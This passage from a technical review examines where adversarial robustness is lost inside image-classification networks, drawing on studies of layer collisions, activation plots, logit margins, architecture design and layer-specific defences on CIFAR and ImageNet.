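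A different measure also points to later layers. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) measures how much information neurons still carry under the worst perturbation. In the second layer, neurons of a naturally trained network were clearly more vulnerable than those of an adversarially trained one, but not enough to rule out a robust classifier after them. The difference was larger in higher layers, where it could limit the robustness of the whole network.

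### Adding a random projection

The collision test therefore reveals little about the wide layers of a convolutional network. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that it attributes every vulnerability to the layers that reduce the dimension, because later layers could in principle undo a bad choice made by any other layer. They instead apply a random linear projection P to fewer dimensions after the layer and look for collisions in P(f(x)) rather than f(x). They report that this gives non-trivial information about how well a layer's features suit a robust classifier.

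A projection helps because it makes the collision test sensitive to amplification, as a linear example shows. Suppose one layer outputs (x₁, x₂) and another outputs (x₁, 20x₂), with the same clean inputs as before, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both layers are injective, so ε* is 1 for both. Suppose the projection then adds the two coordinates of each output with equal weights. The first layer gives x₁ + x₂, and ε* falls to 0.71. The second gives x₁ + 20x₂, and ε* falls to 0.05. The second drop is larger because a direction that a layer stretches dominates most random mixtures of its outputs.

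That sensitivity depends on the assumption that the later layers mix the features about as indiscriminately as a random matrix would. A trained layer could instead use x₁ and ignore 20x₂, and the second layer would then be as good as the first. A low score after projection therefore means that the class is hard to read from the features, not that it is lost.

The score also depends on how strongly each channel is scaled relative to the others, even when the next layer's weights could reverse the scaling. Multiplying all the channels by the same number does not change the score. The number of dimensions in the random projection matters too. If a layer is linear and injective, projecting its output to at least as many numbers as the image has values almost always keeps the combined map injective, so the test is again uninformative. With very few dimensions, collisions are easy to produce after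 any layer. Scores for different layers are therefore comparable only at the same projected dimension, preferably averaged over several random projections.

### What plots of the activations can establish

Collisions describe what an attacker could do to a layer. Siddiqui and Breuel instead examined the activations that ordinary attacks produce in a ResNet-50 after each of its four stages. They sampled 100 activation vectors from each of 1,000 images, with and without an attack. Each vector contains the values of all channels at a single position in the image. They then plotted the vectors using t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close.

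In the naturally trained network, the clean and attacked vectors already had substantially different distributions after stage 1. After stage 4 they hardly overlapped, even though many of the vectors must have come from the background. In the adversarially trained network, the two distributions matched closely, down to the position of individual peaks. The patterns were similar on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with two other methods of flattening the data.

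Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacks on natural networks create new kinds of features instead of imitating those of another class, and that the early layers are responsible. The plots support the claim about new features. But they don't show that class information is lost in the early layers, because they distinguish only clean from attacked vectors, not one class from another. The separation between clean and attacked vectors, if anything, suggests that the information survives. If attacked cats occupy one region, attacked dogs another, and both lie far from all clean images, later layers could learn to classify all of them correctly. The class of an attacked cat is lost only if its activations coincide with those of a dog, clean or attacked.

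The same reasoning applies to the robust network, where overlap doesn't imply that the classes are well separated. Siddiqui and Breuel suspect that attacks which still succeed on this network turn one class's features into another's while staying within the clean distribution. Such attacks would be closer to real collisions than those on the natural network.

*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) adds class labels to the analysis. The study attacked the naturally trained WRN-28-10 from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and made a t-SNE map for each layer, with each image as one point. An attacked image overlaps with its clean version if it is closer to that version than any clean image of another class is. Almost all pairs overlapped in the first layers, and the share fell most sharply in stage 3. Almost no pairs overlapped after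 that stage's first block with the 8/255 limit, or after its second block with an L2 limit of 0.5.

This puts the separation much later than Siddiqui and Breuel's plots do. The networks differ, but it may matter more whether each point represents one position or a whole photograph. A faint texture added to a blank wall can produce a vector at one position that is unlike that of any clean wall. The activations of the whole photograph may still be far closer to those of its clean version than to those of any other photograph. Both results could therefore be correct for the early layers.

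Valentim and colleagues also examined a network designed by evolutionary search. Under the 8/255 limit, the overlap fell significantly at one of its early convolutions and returned to nearly 1 a few layers later. Later layers can't restore lost class information, so the fall must have had another cause. Either the network moved the attacked images in a way that it later reversed, or the map was misleading. The result for the WRN-28-10 may be specific to that set of weights, because Valentim and colleagues failed to reproduce it when they retrained the model.

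A t-SNE plot can reveal a possible difference between two groups of activations. One can check for the difference by training a classifier to tell the groups apart in the original space and reporting its error rate. Overlap in the plot is less informative because the groups may differ in a direction that the two-dimensional plot leaves out. The width of a gap means little, and gaps can't be compared across layers because t-SNE maps each layer separately.

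### Following one image

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, traced individual images through a network. For each image, they searched for a small set of channels that is enough to preserve the network's prediction, which they called the image's data path. In one example, an attack made the network classify a panda photograph as a monkey. The attacked image's data path diverged from the clean panda's at a layer they label L_A and began to merge with a clean monkey's at a later layer, L_C. A channel at L_A failed to detect the outline of the panda's ear, so a channel at L_C failed to detect the ear. The network also detected a monkey's face that wasn't there.

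In this case the network stopped representing the image as a panda before it started representing it as a monkey. However, data paths aren't unique. In a six-layer network, Cao and colleagues found two almost equally good paths for one photograph of a deer, which used different channels to detect the deer's head. They reduce this ambiguity by favouring channels that the compared images share. Even so, if a channel is missing from a path, the information isn't necessarily lost, since another channel may carry it.

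### Reading the class before the last layer

If intermediate layers still encode the correct class, a simple classifier should be able to recover it from their representations. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that in ResNet-152 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, these representations still largely matched the original class when an attack changed the final answer. Attacks aimed at one intermediate layer had only a limited effect on classification from other layers.

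Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, built a classifier from this kind of evidence. For each class, they average the activations of the training images after every residual block, and call the sequence of averages the class's feature path. At each block, the classifier assigns a test image to the class whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the image's activations. If an image isn't similar enough to any class path, the classifier treats it as attacked and chooses its class by a vote across blocks 2, 3 and 4. For all other images, it uses the network's usual prediction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

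| ResNet-18 | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural training, ordinary output | 92.24 | 4.9 |
| Natural training, feature paths | 80.01 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary output | 78.48 | 50.74 |

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary networks are inherently robust. But their attack, 20 steps of AutoPGD within the 8/255 limit, increased only the loss of the network's ordinary output, so its objective didn't reward disturbing the middle layers more than that required. An attacker who knows about the feature paths could include the cosine similarities in the loss, since they are differentiable. Sun and colleagues report no such attack, so 46.1% isn't comparable with the adversarially trained network's 50.74%, which was measured under an attack on the classifier in use.

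The choice of layers also favours the method. Sun and colleagues selected the blocks that classified attacked images best, and set the detection threshold using both clean and attacked images. Blocks 3 and 4 without block 2 gave 45.12%, so most of the result doesn't depend on combining all three.

The experiment is more convincing as a measurement of where information survives. The network's ordinary output was right for fewer than 5% of the attacked images, while comparing features from several blocks earlier with class averages gave the right class for many more. For those images, the class information was still available and the later layers misread it. The experiment doesn't show that the information was lost for the remaining images, because class averages are a weak way to read early features and a better classifier might have recovered more of them.

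In Bakiskan and colleagues' retraining experiment, PGD targeted the complete network, which avoids the problem of the uninformed attacker. The result for a naturally trained stem and stage 1 means that these layers preserved enough class information for later layers to classify at least 43% of the test images correctly under PGD.

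## What do the last stage and the logits contribute?

For many attacked images, the features a few blocks before the output still reveal the right class, so the mistake must happen between those features and the logits. The last step is a single linear layer, whose effect on a perturbation we can calculate exactly.

### From the features to the margin

The linear layer computes each class's logit as w · h plus a bias, where w is the class's weight vector and h contains the pooled features. Here is an invented example with three features, two classes and no biases.

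| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the image | 2 | 1 | 5 | |
| Weights for "cat" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Weights for "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cat minus dog | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 (the margin) |

A perturbation δ of the features changes the margin by

(w_cat − w_dog) · δ.

Adding 4 to feature 3 raises both logits by 4 and leaves the margin at 3. The perturbation (−1.2, 0.6, 0) has a length of only 1.34, but it lowers the cat logit by 2.4 and raises the dog logit by 0.6, which reduces the margin to 0. No shorter perturbation can do this, because this one points in the opposite direction to the cat weight vector minus the dog weight vector.

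Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the general formula. If the network predicts class y with logit z_y, the distance from the features to the boundary with class j is

(z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖,

or 3/√5 in the example. The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the closest. If a third class, "truck", had a logit of only 5 but a weight vector 4 away from that of "cat", its boundary would be at a distance of 4/4 = 1, closer than that of "dog".

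In a network with 64 pooled features, a random perturbation of length 1.34 would typically change the cat–dog margin by about 0.4 instead of 3. Growth in the last stage, such as the late jump in ResNet-110, therefore reduces robustness only to the extent that the perturbation points along one of these differences between weight vectors.

### The certified radius

An attacker can change only the image. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of K in the L2 norm, an image perturbation δ changes the logits by a vector Δ no longer than K · ‖δ‖. The gap between two logits changes most when Δ lowers one and raises the other by the same amount t. Its length is then √2 · t and the gap shrinks by 2t, or √2 · ‖Δ‖. A margin m therefore stays positive as long as √2 · K · ‖δ‖ < m, and no perturbation shorter than

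r = m / (√2 · K)

can change the answer. This is the certified radius. With a margin of 3 and K = 2, it is 1.06.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) bases a training method on this radius and treats the last linear layer separately. Suppose the layers before it have a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the cat–dog example. The linear layer's spectral norm is 2.30, so K is at most 4.61 and the formula gives a radius of 0.46. Treating the last layer separately means dividing the distance in feature space, 1.34, by 2, which gives a radius of 0.67. The first radius is smaller because the spectral norm includes the effect of feature 3, which moves both logits together and can't change the answer.

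Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to other norms in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If K bounds the ratio of the largest change in any logit to the largest change in any pixel value, √2 becomes 2, because each of the two logits can move by the full amount. They also point out that the radius guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a misclassified image has a certified radius too.

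### Multiplying the logits by 10

Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies the gain, the constant K and the margin by 10, so the certified radius and every prediction stay the same. A gain measured at the logits therefore means little until one compares it with the margin.

Scaling the logits does change the probabilities. In the two-class example, a margin of 3 gives "cat" a probability of 95%, and a margin of 30 gives it practically 100%. Natural training can therefore lower the loss on correctly classified images just by enlarging the logits. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that the usual loss functions effectively maximise the logit margin, which doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary further from the image.

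The scale of the logits also affects the loss under attack. Dividing the logits of Bakiskan and colleagues' natural network by 10 would reduce its loss from 38.05 to about 4 without stopping any of the attacks. Smaller logits could therefore account for some of the improvement in loss that seems to come from the early layers.

### Smaller logits after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logits. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared naturally and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random seeds for each. After adversarial training, the largest logit was much lower on average. The gap between the two largest logits was also smaller, and its distribution peaked near zero, with few values above 5.

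Within an adversarially trained network, however, images with larger gaps survived attacks more often. Their logits share the same scale, so a larger gap can indicate a greater distance from the decision boundary. Logits in different networks can have different scales, so comparing their gaps is a poor way to compare the networks' robustness. In the naturally trained networks, the gap couldn't predict which images would survive, because the attacks succeeded on every image.

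Ngnawé and colleagues tested the link to distance directly. For each of the 10,000 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, then ranked the images by the size of that perturbation and by their logit gap. The rank correlation reached 0.86 in adversarially trained networks, so the two rankings put about 93% of image pairs in the same order. The search gives an upper limit on the distance, since a smaller perturbation might also change the prediction, but its estimate of the share of images that withstand perturbations of 8/255 was close to AutoAttack's.

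Two wide residual networks, both trained with methods that aim to increase the distance to the boundary in image space, had much weaker correlations. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a separate function that estimated this distance better from the networks' features. The features therefore contained information about an image's vulnerability that was missing from the gap between its logits.

### Can the right logits make a network robust?

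If small logits were the cause of robustness, a network could become robust by learning to imitate them. Seguin and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They trained the students only on clean CIFAR-10 images and altered the teacher's logits in several ways. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Logits that the student learned to reproduce | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
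|---|---|---|
| All ten from the robust teacher | 75.2 | 30.4 |
| Largest in place, other nine shuffled | 77.6 | 13.3 |
| The same, with the teacher's wrong answers corrected | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| Robust teacher's values, assigned to classes in the natural teacher's order | 87.9 | 0.0 |

The last student learned logits exactly as large as the robust teacher's, with the same gaps between them, but had no robustness. Which classes receive the second, third and fourth highest logits evidently matters more than how large the logits are. Students came within 1% of the unaltered student's robustness only when the seven largest logits stayed with their original classes. Correcting the robust teacher's wrong answers had such a large effect partly because the teacher misclassified about a fifth of its training images, and its mistakes contain information about which classes look alike.

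By Seguin and colleagues' estimates, the students also differed in how widely the perturbed versions of an image spread at each layer. In the students without robustness, the spread grew quickly in the early layers, as it did in the natural teacher. The students' training differed only in the target logits, so logits that encode the right relations between classes can change how a network's first blocks respond to a perturbation, even if the network is never trained on attacked images. But no student was as robust as the robust teacher, which scored 41.5%.

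### Clusters of features

The linear layer works best if images of the same class have similar features. *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this for every convolution in adversarially trained ResNet-18s. They averaged the activations of the training images in each class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. The share of correct assignments, which they call clustering accuracy, rose with depth and in the last layers was close to the network's ordinary accuracy.

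They then attacked the images with 100-step PGD, which uses only the logits, and with LAFEAT, which also uses the activations of intermediate layers to search for a perturbation. Under PGD, clustering accuracy in the late layers again approached the network's accuracy. LAFEAT damaged the clusters less than PGD at every stage and, on average, moved the activations of the last convolution less, but it made the network misclassify more images.

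| Form of adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.75% | 37.05% |
| TRADES | 44.88% | 42.02% |
| MART | 44.68% | 40.35% |
| AWP | 47.07% | 46.14% |

So for some images under LAFEAT, the last convolution's activations were still nearest to the average of the right class, but the network gave the wrong answer. In the cat–dog example, a short perturbation along w_cat − w_dog similarly flips the answer while moving the features only slightly.

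Classifying by the nearest class average wouldn't necessarily be safer, because LAFEAT didn't attack that classifier. Jin and colleagues found that training can reduce the problem. They penalized the spread of each class around its average in the last residual block, and also trained on perturbations that shift the activations less. Robust accuracy under the most effective of their attacks in each case rose by 1.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the network and the form of adversarial training. Because they changed both the penalty and the perturbations, the improvement can't be attributed to tighter clusters alone.

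### A smaller last stage

In a wide residual network, the last stage contains most of the weights, about three quarters of them in WRN-34-10. That network has three stages of five blocks, each ten times the usual width. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial training needs most of the weights in the last stage. They adversarially trained the network on CIFAR-10 with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, covering all 125 combinations, and then varied the width of one stage at a time. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

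| Blocks per stage | Width factor per stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 46.2 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |
| 7, 5, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 17.6 million | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 9, 7, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 22.2 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 (reported again) | 46.2 million | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 6 | 24.1 million | 86.80% | 53.57% |
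| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 2 | 12.7 million | 86.79% | 53.95% |

The ordinary network ranked 45th of the 125, and the five best all had one or three blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from stage 1 or 2, however, reduced robustness. The two results for the ordinary network differ by 0.6 points, so differences of that size may be noise, but the gain from narrowing stage 3 is more than three times as large.

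In the width experiment, Hanxun Huang and colleagues removed capacity from stage 3 and added none elsewhere, so the gain in robustness can't come from using the same capacity better. A wide last stage itself seems to reduce robustness. But a network with no stage 3 was about two points less robust than the ordinary one, so the stage also contributes something.

They attribute the gain to a lower Lipschitz constant. As stage 3 shrank, their estimate of the constant for the whole network fell, and the attack changed fewer predictions. But narrowing stage 2 also lowered the estimate, and robustness didn't improve. Their theory shows that, with random weights of a fixed variance, narrowing any stage lowers an upper bound on the constant, so it doesn't single out the last stage either.

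Another explanation may be reduced overfitting late in adversarial training, because a smaller last stage has less capacity to memorise attacked training images. Hanxun Huang and colleagues slimmed down two other architectures, a VGG-11 and a DenseNet-121, by the same rule, and their results fit this explanation. At the end of training, the slimmer versions were 1.2 and 0.6 points more robust under AutoAttack. At each network's best point during training, the differences were only 0.8 and 0.2 points. Less overfitting could therefore account for part of the gain, though perhaps not all of it.

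### Capacity moved to the earlier stages

Most later designs shrink the last stage and enlarge the others. Hanxun Huang and colleagues' final design, WRN-34-R, has width factors of 20, 20 and 8. They found that its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than that of WRN-34-12, which has nearly the same number of parameters, across several training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

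This comparison isn't fair even with equal numbers of parameters, because the amount of computation differs. In WRN-34-10, a convolution in stage 3 applies 3.7 million weights at 64 positions, while one in stage 1 applies 230,000 weights at 1,024 positions. Both need about 236 million multiplications. Each parameter in stage 1 is therefore used in 16 times as many multiplications as one in stage 3, so a design that moves parameters to earlier stages needs much more computation.

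Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) retested both networks in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* and also reported their computation. The accuracies are for networks trained with TRADES and tested with AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% | 26.31% |
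| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% | 26.28% |

WRN-34-R's advantage falls from 1.3 points to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100 when it is compared with WRN-46-14, an ordinary network that needs about as much computation. However, WRN-34-R needs only about half as many parameters.

A smaller last stage also does well when computation is nearly constant. Shihua Huang and colleagues trained networks with 343 ways of dividing depth among the stages and 512 ways of dividing width, then ranked those with the same total depth or width. The best had blocks in a ratio of about 2:2:1 and width factors of about 2:2.5:1, while the worst had most of their blocks in stage 3. A block of a given width factor takes about the same computation in every stage, so extra computation can't explain the result for depth. That result shows that a block is more useful early in the network than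 late, but not that a late block does harm.

The pattern extends to ImageNet. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept the number of parameters in a four-stage ResNet-50 constant and changed its blocks per stage from 3, 4, 6, 3 to 5, 8, 13, 1. Accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.4% to 33.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.4%. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the new network has 27 blocks instead of 16 and needs roughly two thirds more.

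In *RobArch*, changes that leave the last stage alone helped about as much. Replacing ReLU with the smooth activation function SiLU raised robust accuracy to 34.1%, and moving the stem's second downsampling step into stage 1 raised it to 33.1%. Since changes in several places improved robustness, an improvement from changing one stage doesn't prove that the network had been losing robustness there.

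*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the same group's next study, proposes a rule for networks with three to six stages. The rule uses the ratio of each stage's width to its number of blocks, averaged over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50, so they were deeper and narrower. The rule leaves out the last stage because earlier work had found that reducing that stage helps, so the study isn't an independent test of that finding.

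All of these design studies compare adversarially trained networks, and changing the last stage changes their robust accuracy by a few points at most. Naturally trained ResNet-18s have a robust accuracy of zero. The studies can therefore show where capacity is useful during adversarial training, but not where a naturally trained network loses its robustness. A more direct test of whether the extra width amplifies attacks would be to measure the perturbation-to-signal ratio at the input and output of stage 3 in naturally trained networks with a wide and a narrow last stage.

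## Does it matter at which stage a defence acts?

Moving capacity out of the last stage raises the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by a few points. Many other defences leave the stages unchanged and instead filter the activations at chosen layers, add noise to them during training or correct them afterwards. If the same defence worked much better at one stage than at the others, that would suggest which stage most needs defending. However, few studies test the same defence at different layers, and many of the reported gains were measured with attacks that may have failed for reasons other than the network's robustness.

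### Hidden gradients

PGD finds harmful perturbations by following gradients. A defence hides gradients if it makes them zero, random or misleading but leaves the harmful perturbations in place. Suppose a layer rounds every activation to the nearest whole number. Activations of 2.3 and 2.31 both become 2, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a perturbation that raises the activation to 2.6 still changes the output to 3. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute gradients as if the layer copied its input, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Attacks that take the defence into account are called adaptive.

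In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested a defence that acts before the stem by randomly resizing and padding each image. A VGG-16 with this defence classified 80.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when PGD used the gradients of other networks, but only 9.1% when PGD attacked the network directly and 0.2% under BPDA.

Some patterns in the results can suggest that a defence hides gradients, even before anyone runs an adaptive attack. A single-step attack may do more damage than one with many steps, or an attack that uses only the network's outputs may do more than PGD. Accuracy may also stay high at perturbation sizes that should defeat any network. AutoAttack catches some of these cases because its fourth attack, Square, needs no gradients. But AutoAttack isn't adapted to any particular defence, which is why an adaptive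 attack could lower the accuracy of MeanSparse, the second-place leaderboard entry, below its AutoAttack figure.

### A filter at the stem

In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) change only the stem in most of their networks and usually train on clean images. They enlarge the stem's filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, increase their number to 256, and add max pooling, which replaces each activation with the largest in the surrounding 5 × 5 patch. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 1/255.

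| Network and dataset | Clean, ordinary stem | Clean, new stem | Robust, ordinary stem | Robust, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.26 | 83.09 | 12.41 | 55.14 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.34 | 54.86 | 1.01 | 21.58 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.90 | 62.22 | 10.88 | 41.09 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.29 | 87.14 | 42.24 | 62.27 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 69.70 | 60.98 | 24.08 | 28.08 |

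The gains on CIFAR are large, but the perturbation limit is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and clean accuracy falls by 5 to 16 points. Suresh and colleagues also report that their ResNet-20 has higher robust accuracy than an adversarially trained one, but that baseline is weak, at 36.47% for 1/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, though larger, has 44.04% robust accuracy at 8/255, and its accuracy at 1/255 can't be lower.

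The AutoAttack figures are the most reliable here. In five of the seven networks with the new stem, single-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than 40 steps of PGD did, though by at most 1.3 points. A well-tuned PGD attack should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM.

To find out which change matters, Suresh and colleagues tried all the combinations on ResNet-20. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 in percent.

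| Change to the stem | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.26 | 27.22 |
| More filters | 91.16 | 29.91 |
| Max pooling | 88.35 | 45.37 |
| Larger filters | 85.68 | 45.54 |
| More and larger filters | 86.64 | 40.12 |
| More filters and max pooling | 89.72 | 49.92 |
| Larger filters and max pooling | 80.99 | 51.71 |
| All three | 83.09 | 59.93 |

Max pooling alone accounts for more than half of the gain and lowers clean accuracy by less than three points. Combining it with more filters gives almost as much robustness as combining it with larger filters, and keeps clean accuracy almost nine points higher.

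The perturbation also grows less with the new stem. We can calculate from Suresh and colleagues' measurements that the typical change per value grew about sevenfold between the image and the output of the first residual block in the ordinary ResNet-20, but only 1.7-fold with the new stem. However, they divide the perturbation by the brightest value in the image, not by the size of the clean activations, so a stem that halved all its outputs would look like a better filter even though it had halved the signal too.

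On full ImageNet, the new stem wasn't enough without adversarial training. After training on single-step attacks, a ResNet-50 with the new stem reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.05% for one with the ordinary stem. An accuracy of 1.05% is so low that the training had probably failed, as single-step adversarial training sometimes does. Another group's adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 24.32%. The new stem may therefore have helped partly by making training more stable.

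Nobody knows from these experiments whether the stem is the best place for the filter, because Suresh and colleagues didn't try it anywhere else.

### Denoising and alignment in the first few layers

Feature denoising, the method of Xie and colleagues, adds operations inside the network that try to remove noise from the activations. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, compare a version of it with their own method, using a small convolutional network without skip connections. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss,

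Σ βᵢ · (1 − cos(Fᵢ, gᵢ)),

where Fᵢ contains the activations at layer i, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and βᵢ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient points in the same direction as the activations. In that case, a small perturbation at right angles to the activations leaves the loss almost unchanged, and only lengthening or shortening the whole vector has a first-order effect.

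Lin and colleagues applied the penalty to either the first layer or the first three layers. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, for images that every network classified correctly before the attack. APGD is short for AutoPGD, and its targeted version pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class. PI-FGSM++ is an iterative variant of FGSM.

| Attack | Natural training | Adversarial training | Denoising, layers 1 and 2 | Alignment, layer 1 | Alignment, layers 1 to 3 |
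|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 16.55 | 73.17 | 74.57 |
| PI-FGSM++ | 8.93 | 21.63 | 13.48 | 71.84 | 74.31 |
| APGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 43.03 | 55.41 | 57.82 |
| Square | 8.13 | 27.90 | 28.20 | 54.34 | 57.25 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00 | 28.04 | 29.34 | 21.53 | 19.35 |

Under PGD, alignment seems far better than adversarial training. But Square, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy with alignment by another 17 to 19 points, and targeted APGD lowers it to about 20%, so PGD was evidently following misleading gradients. Lin and colleagues describe their method as forcing perturbations into directions that are naturally less effective, which could protect a network from PGD without protecting it from an attack that searches better.

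Since every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the lowest figure in each column is the most informative. It is 21.6% for adversarial training, 21.5% for alignment in one layer, 19.4% for alignment in three and 13.5% for denoising. On this evidence, alignment is no improvement on adversarial training. The paper's AutoAttack results can't show which is better, because even the undefended network scores 86% in them.

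The comparison between one layer and three is also inconclusive. Aligning three layers instead of one adds one to three points under most attacks, but loses two under targeted APGD, where results vary by five to seven points between runs. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment helps most in the first layer, but they never aligned a later layer on its own. The alignment carried over poorly to new images. In the penalised layers, the cosine was about 0.94 on training images and between 0.47 and 0.54 on test images.

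### Noise at different depths

Liu and colleagues' own method, adversarial noise propagation, does vary the position. During training, it adds noise rₘ to the activations at layer m, chosen to increase the loss. The network processes each batch of clean images k times, and after each pass the noise becomes

rₘ ← (1 − η) · rₘ + (ε/k) · gₘ / ‖gₘ‖,

where gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations, ε sets the size of the steps and η makes older noise fade. Ordinary training computes these gradients anyway to update the weights, so each pass costs little extra. After training, the noise is gone and the network runs as usual.

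Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The PGD and BPDA attacks limit perturbations to 8/255, while the C&W attack searches for perturbations with a small L2 norm.

| Training | Clean | PGD | BPDA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 85.1 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Noise propagation | 92.1 | 29.9 | 54.0 | 47.3 |

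Noise propagation lowers clean accuracy by only one point, but its robust accuracy is at most 29.9%, well below that of adversarial training. The 54.0% under BPDA is less impressive than it looks, because the trained network contains nothing for BPDA to approximate and the attack amounts to five ordinary gradient steps. In a VGG-16, adding the noise to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 41.4% to 44.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. Liu and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which their paper predates.

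One study trained many VGG-16s on CIFAR-10 with noise in different convolutions and attacked them with FGSM. With noise in a single layer, robustness fell as that layer moved deeper. With noise in the first m layers, robustness was highest at m = 4 and fell when more layers had noise. The study concludes that shallow layers are more critical to robustness.

Another explanation is that early noise reaches more of the network. Noise added at the first convolution passes through the 12 later ones, so they all learn to process disturbed activations. Noise added at the thirteenth does not train the earlier convolutions to handle disturbed inputs. Early noise would therefore help more even if every layer were equally fragile.

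The comparison may also favour early layers because Liu and colleagues add the same amount of noise at each layer, although activations differ in size. If the noise has length 1 and the clean activations have length 120 in an early layer and 10 in a late one, the noise is less than 1% of the activations' length in the early layer and 10% in the late one. Late noise might have worked better if they had scaled it to the size of the layer's activations.

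Some of their other results fit the conclusion less well. When they perturbed the seventh convolution together with one deeper convolution, the best partner was the thirteenth, the deepest available. They also replaced the stored averages of one normalisation layer in a trained network with those of a natural network, which did the most harm in early layers. But this test has the same problem as the noise, because a mismatch in an early layer disturbs the input to every later one.

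Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the noise can move the output. The bound adds up one term for each noisy layer, and the terms for earlier layers contain more weight matrices. They infer that early noise has more influence, but an upper bound doesn't show whether the layers amplify the noise or shrink it.

Kumari and colleagues' latent adversarial training gave nearly the opposite result, working better at deeper layers except near the end of the network. The two findings are compatible because Kumari and colleagues' method also attacks the images. Those attacks already disturb the early layers, so more noise there may add little. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the images stay clean, and the early noise substitutes for an attack on the image.

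### A penalty on the most disturbed layer

Khalooei and colleagues act on the layers that their relative-error rule flags as vulnerable. They train the network adversarially and add each flagged layer's perturbation-to-signal ratio, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. The added terms penalise differences between the activations of clean and attacked images at those layers.

They compare positions only on a toy problem, in which a fully connected network with three hidden layers separates two interlocking half-circles of points in a plane. The table gives accuracy in percent under FGSM with perturbations limited to 0.3.

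| Form of adversarial training | No penalty | Penalty on layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.33 | 80.74 | 81.51 | 84.01 |
| PGD | 76.61 | 76.22 | 75.16 | 77.01 |
| Fast (single-step, random start) | 78.35 | 76.34 | 77.38 | 81.53 |
| TRADES | 74.20 | 76.37 | 76.98 | 81.25 |

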